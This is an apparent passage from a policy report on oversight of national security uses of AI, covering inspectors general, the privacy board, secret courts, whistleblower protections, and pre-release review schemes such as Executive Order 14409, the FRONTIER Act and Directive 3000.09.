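The President appoints the Department of Defense's inspector general with the Senate's consent. The Inspector General Act, as reproduced by the inspector general's office, requires the President to choose on the basis of integrity and ability, without regard to party. The Act also generally bars agency heads from stopping an inquiry.

The Pentagon is an exception. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the inspector general under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an inquiry needs information on certain subjects, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may prohibit the inspector general from starting or finishing such an inquiry, according to an older version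 of the provision in LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*. An inquiry into the launcher model would almost certainly need information on one of these subjects.

When a secretary uses this power, the inspector general must report it to congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give the committees reasons. The CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors general, and must give the intelligence committees their reasons within seven days of using them.

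An official can also hinder an inquiry without prohibiting it. In March 2025 Hegseth sent the times of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and the inspector general investigated. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*, an opinion piece that quotes the resulting report at length, says that Hegseth declined an interview and would not give investigators direct access to his phone. His office had a transcript of the chat but refused to provide it because the White House had created it.

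The inspector general still published findings that embarrassed a sitting secretary, concluding that Hegseth had broken department policy and sent information that could have endangered American personnel. It was harder to determine whether the information was classified, because the secretary has the authority to decide what the department classifies. According to DoD OIG's *Pete Hegseth IG Report on Signal Scandal* (2025), Hegseth said he had determined the details were unclassified or safe to declassify. The same problem could arise with an AI system if the official under investigation also approved its classification guide.

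The President can remove an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed a large group without this notice, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch. Ali and Stewart of Reuters reported that at least 17 had been dismissed across the government by that autumn. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone, partly because the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again. Storch's successor, Platte Moring, took office on December 22, 2025, according to DoD OIG's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025). for250more's *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025* reports that the Senate had approved him in a single 53–43 vote on 97 nominees. The dismissals may make inspectors general hesitate to start inquiries that the White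 House would dislike.

Memos that Hegseth issued in September 2025 also give investigators seven days to assess whether a complaint is credible and direct the military services to explore using AI to sort complaints (Nieberg (2025), in *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations*). Some delays in the complaint system were real, and a deadline could help people facing weak accusations. But seven days is very short when the evidence is in a special access program that the investigator does not yet have access to.

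The public may learn only that a report exists. In February 2026 the office listed an evaluation of how the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command shares intelligence with partners, but noted that no redacted version was available (DoD OIG, 2026). The office's most relevant public project on AI companies is an audit of how the Pentagon awards contracts, loans and investments. The office announced the audit on November 20, 2026, and it covers an industry that the memo calls "super intelligence", according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). The auditors will look for improper influence and leaks of nonpublic information. They could find that a company won its agreement unfairly, but the audit's stated purpose does not cover how officials use the company's model.

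### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews what the executive branch does to fight terrorism. It could review an AI model that searched Americans' phone records for terrorists, but not one used to target a foreign army. Its members can read classified files, and it can ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside the government. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board must publish its reports as far as classification allows.

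On January 27, 2025, Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The board needs three members to conduct business. It also lost its quorum in 2017, when members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, before two of them left (The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017)).

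PCLOB's staff continue to issue reports under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. In an April 2026 report, they praised Section 702 surveillance and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque, a civil liberties advocate, who called it "a BethCLOB report". The criticism is fair about the board's structure, since no Democratic member could dissent. But the staff also criticize agencies. A later report, which PCLOB's *Events and Press* summarizes, concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and did little to guide spending.

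Felten and LeBlanc sued, and in May 2025 a district court ordered the government to reinstate them. The judge held that Congress had meant to restrict the President's power to remove board members and could lawfully do so, according to the National Law Review. The government appealed, and the appeals court paused the case while the Supreme Court considered the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in that case, overturning a 1935 precedent (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

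That ruling concerned agencies that "exercise executive power", according to *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The privacy board investigates and advises but can't issue orders, so its dismissed members may be able to argue that the ruling doesn't cover them. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer made a related argument to the appeals court in November, pointing out that Congress had taken the board out of the President's executive office and deleted a key clause from its statute. The case appears to be undecided, and the board's website still named only Williams in late November.

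### Secret hearings and blocked lawsuits

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may conduct certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. The Chief Justice selects its 11 members from federal district judges, who have life tenure, and they serve on the court for up to seven years. They can read classified evidence, reject or narrow a surveillance request, and order the government to correct violations. Usually only the government's lawyers appear before them.

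A 2015 law gave the court a panel of cleared outside advisers. When a request raises a new or significant legal question, the judges must appoint an adviser or explain why they have not. The adviser can argue for privacy or explain a technology. An adviser could be very useful if the NSA wanted to let a model choose whom to monitor, because the adviser could challenge the agency's account of how the model works. The law also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable, or at least a summary.

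The judges still depend on what the agency tells them. In January 2009 the Justice Department informed the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new phone records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. The agency explained that no single person had understood the system's whole technical design. Judge Reggie Walton then required the NSA to get approval for nearly every search for months, but the violations had gone on for more than two years before anyone told him. A learned model would make this kind of misunderstanding more likely, even if nobody intended to mislead the court.

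Ordinary courts can hear disputes about any kind of AI, but only if somebody sues. Deeks made this point in a lecture summarized in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), and added that judges defer heavily to the executive on national security. Someone harmed by a secret system may also be unable to prove it, and courts normally dismiss a case if the plaintiff can't show an injury.

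If a lawsuit does begin, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must personally review the matter and formally claim the privilege, and the judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm. The Supreme Court set out this procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. A bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers wanted the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

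The state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit as well as keep evidence out of it. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by five men who said that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The court ruled six to five that the company could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of state secrets. An AI developer could get the same protection if someone sued it over a secret targeting system.

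Secrecy can also hurt a company that wants to sue the government. In 1991 the Navy canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and blamed the contractors for delays. They replied that the government had failed to share secret stealth knowledge that they needed. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging such a defense, the court grants neither side relief and leaves the parties where they were. If an AI developer stopped work over a forbidden use of its model, courts might likewise be unable to decide who had broken the agreement. This is a strong reason for the contract to provide for a dispute panel whose members hold security clearances.

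In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that combining commercial and government secrecy puts training data and decision processes out of reach of plaintiffs and independent auditors. The foundation, a digital rights group that has spent decades fighting secret surveillance in court, wants Congress to replace classification by executive order with rules in statute. This might give judges firmer grounds to question a secrecy claim.

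### The warrantless surveillance program

The surveillance program that President George W. Bush secretly approved on October 4, 2001 severely tested all of these checks. Without warrants, the NSA collected the contents of international calls and emails when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of who had called or emailed whom, including records of Americans' calls and emails. The agency could not have done this on the same scale without help from telecommunications companies.

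The White House allowed very few people to know about the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved it on the day he learned of it. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions, and his supervisor did not know the program existed. The surveillance court's presiding judge was told in January 2002. Except for the next presiding judge, the court's other judges were not told until January 2006. A few leaders in Congress received briefings that they could not discuss with their staff. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate what he had heard.

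The NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, gained access to the program in August 2002, about ten months after collection began. His office could then check whether analysts were obeying the President's order, but it could not properly assess whether the order was legal because the White House refused to let Brenner see Yoo's opinion. According to a draft history by his office, which Edward Snowden later leaked, Brenner found it strange that the NSA had to run a legally doubtful program without knowing the legal theory behind it.

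The companies saw even less. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that they had regularly received letters stating that the President had authorized the activities and that the Attorney General had determined them to be lawful. One letter, covering less than 60 days, instead attributed the legal judgment to the President's counsel. According to the leaked draft, one company's chief lawyer wanted to consult outside attorneys, and the NSA decided not to pursue the partnership because of the risk of exposure.

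That exceptional letter followed the most effective challenge to the program, which came from government lawyers. After Yoo left, Jack Goldsmith took over the office that had issued the opinions and concluded that part of the program lacked a sound legal basis. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to approve its renewal. The White House renewed it with its own counsel's signature instead, but Comey, the FBI director and others prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program. The public and most of Congress didn't learn about the dispute until after *The New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005.

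Courts did little afterward. Customers sued the companies, but in 2008 Congress gave immunity to those that had acted on written assurances that the program was authorized and lawful. The letters had given those assurances. The law therefore protected companies that accepted a two-sentence assurance and gave them little reason to demand the legal analysis.

The same law ordered a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, who published an unclassified summary in July 2009. They interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and two senior White House aides declined to take part. The Justice Department's inspector general found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on one lawyer, whose analysis had factual errors that a colleague might have caught. The FBI's counterterrorism staff said that most of the leads they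 received had no connection to terrorism. At the CIA, too few working-level analysts had access to make full use of the information. The extreme secrecy therefore made the program less useful as well as harder to control.

The review was thorough, but it came almost eight years after the program began. An AI developer that is told only that a use is lawful is in much the same position as the telephone companies were. It should ask that a company lawyer with a security clearance be allowed to read the legal opinion before the work starts, and that the relevant inspector general have access from the first day.

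### British and Canadian comparisons

In Britain a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the use of surveillance powers. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner for three years on the recommendation of the country's top judges and the justice minister. Removing the commissioner requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except in narrow cases such as a criminal conviction. The agencies and the companies that help them carry out warrants must give the commissioner the information he needs.

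The commissioner and his colleagues also act before surveillance begins. A warrant for the most intrusive powers needs a minister's signature and then a judicial commissioner's approval, and the minister can't override a refusal by the chief commissioner. A statutory panel of technical experts advises him on how new technology affects surveillance, so he can consult it when an agency explains an AI tool badly. He reports every year to the Prime Minister, who must publish the report but may remove passages that would harm national security. His powers would not cover a military model for finding missile launchers.

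The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the policy, spending and past operations of the intelligence agencies. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members and the two Houses appoint them. They can read secret documents, but a minister may withhold particular information. The Prime Minister also receives each report before Parliament does and can remove sensitive material. The committee finished its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. The committee has also complained that intelligence work has moved to departments outside its remit, and work on AI could easily do the same.

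British courts have ways to hear secret evidence that American courts largely lack. In some civil cases, a judge can consider it in a closed hearing while a cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party, so the hearing is still unfair in an important way. A separate tribunal for surveillance complaints can decide legal questions on assumed facts, without the government confirming them. In 2015 it used this method to rule that Britain's rules for receiving NSA intercepts had been unlawful because they were secret. A court could use the same method for AI by deciding whether a certain use of a model would be legal if it happened.

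Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a broader remit than either British body. It can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department, so it can follow a model's results from an intelligence agency to the police. The government appoints its members for up to five years after consulting the leaders of other parties, and can remove them only for cause. The agency has a right to see all information a department holds, including legal advice, except cabinet confidences. It publishes an annual report and must notify the responsible minister if it thinks an activity may have broken the law.

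Canada's review agency can only make recommendations, and it has complained about limited access to the systems of the country's signals intelligence agency. It has a right to information held by departments but not by their suppliers. If an AI developer kept the only record of a model's failures, the reviewers might need the company's cooperation or a contract clause to see it. Still, Canada's approach would suit AI better than the American practice of dividing oversight by agency and topic, because the same model can serve an army, a spy agency and a police force.

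### An engineer's lawful route

Suppose the engineer on the launcher program discovers that analysts are approving alerts in two seconds each, although the rules require a real check. She can tell a cleared supervisor, the contracting officer, or the Defense Department's inspector general. She can also go to cleared staff of a congressional committee, though it is safer to let the inspector general's office arrange this. She must use a secure system, because describing the problem in an ordinary email, even to her company's own lawyer, may itself be a security violation.

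The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a more formal route to Congress. A person with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity, reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the person may contact the committees directly after getting instructions for doing so securely. Because the launcher model belongs to the Army, the engineer might not qualify for this route.

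An agency head can also hold up a complaint. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it weeks later, only after the inspector general had revealed that a complaint existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

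The 1998 Act created a reporting channel but did not protect the people who use it. President Obama added some protection in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred retaliation against intelligence employees who report through approved channels. It also barred agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment. An employee can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. The directive's protection against dismissal did not cover contractors. Congress extended protection to them in 2018, but they still have no clear right to sue under the 2018 law.

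The engineer would be better protected under a separate law for defense contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701. If her company fires her for reporting a legal violation related to its contract, the inspector general investigates, and the department can order the company to rehire her and pay lost wages. If she gets no remedy, she can sue the company. In March 2026 the inspector general upheld a retaliation complaint at a logistics contractor in Indiana, according to DoD OIG's *Press Releases* (2026).

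That law doesn't cover employees of intelligence agencies' contractors when they report on those agencies' activities. The engineer could therefore lose her right to sue if the NSA took over the program, even if her job and the problem she reported were the same. The law also refers to contracts and grants, so a company with an other transaction agreement might argue that it doesn't apply. The parties can avoid that argument by writing the protection into the agreement.

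Retaliation through a security clearance is harder to fight. Without a clearance, the engineer can't do her job, and the company can truthfully say that it had to reassign her. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and lower courts have usually concluded that they can't either. An official may also be able to end her access to the program without revoking her clearance, by deciding that she no longer has a need to know. She then has no formal revocation to appeal.

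A whistleblower's lawyer may also need a clearance. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, who has represented national security whistleblowers. A district judge restored it in December, and the government appealed, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. At the hearing in May 2026 the government argued that courts can't review such decisions. One judge asked whether this would hold if a future Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer representing a Republican. The government's lawyer said it would, and that the only remedies would be impeachment, elections and new legislation (Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). If the government wins, a president could deprive a whistleblower of her lawyer by revoking the lawyer's clearance.

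Going to the press is legally dangerous even after an official complaint has failed. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance project and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. They dropped all ten the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit writing related to their work for prepublication review, in which officials check it for secrets. This duty normally lasts for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The engineer doesn't need this review to complain to an inspector general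 or Congress through secure channels. But if she later wrote an article about why human checks fail, the department she was criticizing could delay it.

### The proposed AI whistleblower law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. It went to the health, education and labor committee, and a bill tracker, WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), showed no further action by mid-June 2026. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. A House discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Unless both chambers pass Grassley's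 bill before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill would protect AI companies' employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal the technology, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. A person facing retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to court. Companies could not use a nondisclosure agreement or an arbitration clause to remove these rights. Grassley's office says such agreements currently discourage AI workers from contacting the government.

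The bill would help the engineer mainly by making her rights depend less on which agency her company worked for and what kind of agreement it had signed. She could also report a danger that broke no law, such as using the launcher model in a forest without testing it there. But the bill would give her no new right to share classified information, and Labor Department investigators would often lack the clearance or need-to-know required to read her evidence. The government could still invoke the state secrets privilege in her lawsuit, and officials could still take away her access to the program.

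Congress could make the bill more useful for classified work by directing those complaints to a cleared inspector general instead of the Labor Department. It could also treat removal from a program as possible retaliation and require the agency to show that it would have removed the engineer even if she had not complained. The agency could suspend her access while the inspector general investigated a genuine security concern, but her employer would have to keep paying her until the investigation ended.

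## Review checkpoints before release and use

At a review checkpoint, a project may not proceed until a named person or body has examined specified evidence. A checkpoint would make someone look for failures before the military starts using the model. By contrast, when an engineer reports that analysts are approving alerts in two seconds, the failure has already begun.

A complete checkpoint has six parts. The trigger is the event that starts the review, such as a planned release or a move from desert to forest operations. The evidence is what the reviewers must see, and the decider is whoever can refuse permission. The deadline limits how long the decision may take. The default determines whether the project goes ahead or waits if the deadline passes without a decision. The sixth part is a written record that others can check later, with some way to appeal the decision.

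People who design reviews often overlook what happens to a project when its review is late, although this can decide the outcome. If the project has to wait, an agency can block it without giving a reason. A developer whose project may go ahead without the review only has to wait for a short-staffed agency to miss the deadline.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified cyber benchmark and design the voluntary framework.

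The benchmark tests only a model's advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The trigger is weak because it relies on developers to come forward. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria are classified, so developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets them. It adds that foreign developers could face problems in their home countries if they gave a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

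A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some news reports described this as 30 days before public release, but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* rejects that reading. The order sets no date for release to anyone beyond those partners. It also doesn't define "trusted partner", except to say that the government and the developer choose the partners together. In theory, a model could stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

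The order gives no official the power to refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also does not state what happens if the 30 days run out or the developer disagrees with the testers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release its model in either case, but would know that it risked legal and financial retaliation. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and under a standard clause at the end, the order gives no one an enforceable right. The order therefore provides no way for a developer to appeal if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model.

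An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the scheme as mandatory in practice but still supports the shorter 30-day period, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. But 30 days is very little time to test a model, agree on what the results mean and fix any problems, particularly for CISA, which has lost a third of its staff under this administration.

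### What is known of the August framework

The framework that officials completed in August may fill some of these gaps, but the government has not published it. An unnamed White House official told Axios at the time that talks with industry about next steps were under way, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. No participant in the August meeting with AI companies has publicly described a final agreement. The more specific claims about the framework come from press reports, some based on unnamed sources.

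Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft, sent joint comments and asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. If the framework doesn't treat such a test as a release, a developer might be able to give some customers a new model before the government has seen it.

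The reported exclusion of open models is a bigger gap. A check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers if it discovers a danger. If officials excluded open models because they thought none was yet skilled enough at hacking to need review, a capability threshold would have been enough to exempt them.

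On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could fix a problem or appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Six AI companies in a separate accord with the White House agreed, after a meeting on December 3, to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, and the White House announced no consequence for missing either date.

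### Did voluntary review become licensing?

The government restricted two companies' models in June, before the framework existed. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the first case began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify removing the models for everyone.

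The Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 12 barred only foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not identify foreign users or its own foreign employees in real time. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts told *WIRED* this might be impossible. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted U.S. companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

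OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial restoration. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

The Center for American Progress cites OpenAI's compliance as evidence for its charge of de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the Anthropic controls because they cut off its developers in Canada.

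Others saw the order as a safeguard against licensing. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised it for keeping engagement before release voluntary but warned that it could still turn into gatekeeping that favors established firms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* takes much the same view. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that Section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. But these writers judged the text in the first days of June, before the government had restricted any model.

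The administration's better defense is what happened afterward. The Commerce Department used an export power that predated the order, OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

I think the critics are right about June, because Anthropic and OpenAI could not offer their newest models broadly until officials were satisfied. They faced the delay of a licensing system without the protections an ordinary license applicant has, such as knowing what to submit, getting a decision with reasons, and being able to appeal. Whether this has become a permanent system depends on how the government has treated later models, which the public can't see because the framework is unpublished.

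### Two bills with opposite starting points

Two bills in Congress would replace some of this discretion with law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't require government approval before every release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure.

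The American AI Security Act would make review before release routine. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be much broader than the benchmark in the June order.

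| Part | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer asks whether its model is covered | The Commerce secretary sees an imminent catastrophic risk | A developer plans to release or substantially modify a covered model |
| Evidence | The classified cyber benchmark and access to the model | A written finding of risk, or a preliminary determination for a provisional order | Access to the model and information about its training, tests and planned use |
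| Decider | The NSA director designates models, but nobody can refuse a release | The Commerce secretary | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access | A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Default | None stated | The order expires unless the secretary makes a fresh finding | The developer may deploy the model |
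| Record or appeal | No appeal | Written reasons, a hearing, court review and a copy to Congress | No appeal reported |

The FRONTIER Act has the best provisions on records and appeals. The secretary must state the conditions for lifting an order, and at the hearing the secretary must justify the order, so the developer doesn't have to prove its model safe. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the secretary had used the power.

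The Act might have changed the reasons for Anthropic's suspension more than its length. The controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days a provisional order allows. But the secretary would have needed at least a preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers only certain causes, such as weapons assistance that is not publicly available. A narrow jailbreak might not have met that standard. The bill makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of such a risk, but an official could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

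The American AI Security Act has a clearer routine, but it lets the developer deploy the model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. This protects companies from an agency that delays because it is short of staff or wants to punish someone. It also makes the review depend on the NSA's capacity to keep up, so the agency could lose its chance to review the most difficult models, which take the longest to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a similar proposal, under which the Commerce Department's testing center would evaluate models before release but developers could go ahead if it ran late.

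S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, is stricter. It would bar developers that had not met its requirements from deploying an advanced system and would fine them at least $1 million a day. This would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it would not make a slow agency work faster.

If the agency's review is late, a middle course would let the developer release the model to a limited group while testing continues for a fixed period. The GPT-5.6 preview worked roughly like this, though without a published end date. The developer could still earn money and discover faults, and the agency would have to explain in writing why it needed more time. I would make this the default for closed commercial models. It would not work for open weights, because the developer could not withdraw them after release.

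Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its new session begins in January. Even if passed, they would do little about the government's own use of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous but lawful military use of a model would not justify an emergency order.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

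The best-known checkpoint on government use is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for development and the head of acquisition for fielding.

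The senior reviewers look for evidence that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon has performed well in realistic tests, and that its design reduces the risk of unintended attacks. The weapon cannot enter service without their approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review. The directive exempts some systems, including human-supervised defenses that intercept missiles heading for a ship or base.

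The trigger for senior review is the weak part because it depends on a disputed term, which makes it easy to avoid. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If analysts began approving every alert in two seconds, the launcher model would work almost like an autonomous weapon, but it still would not go to senior review, and nobody would have changed the software or filed a request.

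The Pentagon's plans make this problem more pressing. Its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a human starting each action today, but envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public can't easily check where it projects a smaller human role.

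In early June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. His memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires yearly reviews of the directive. The deadline fell in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but each revision is also a chance to weaken the directive's senior review. The Pentagon could reduce that concern by publishing the changes and its reasons for them.

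### The October 2024 framework and its replacement

In October 2024, the Biden administration published a framework to accompany National Security Memorandum 25. Its checkpoints for national security AI covered far more than weapons. The framework prohibited agencies, for example, from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

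The framework also defined high-impact uses, in which an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger such things as safety, civil liberties or national security. One example was identifying a person in real time from biometric data alone in order to take military or police action. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and get an evaluation from someone who had not helped build it. It also had to train the operators and keep monitoring the system afterward.

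An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks to safety or privacy, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to explain each waiver in writing and reassess it within a year for it to remain in effect. Each year, the agency also reported an inventory of its high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. The inventory included uses under a waiver and, unlike the civilian inventories, covered secret systems.

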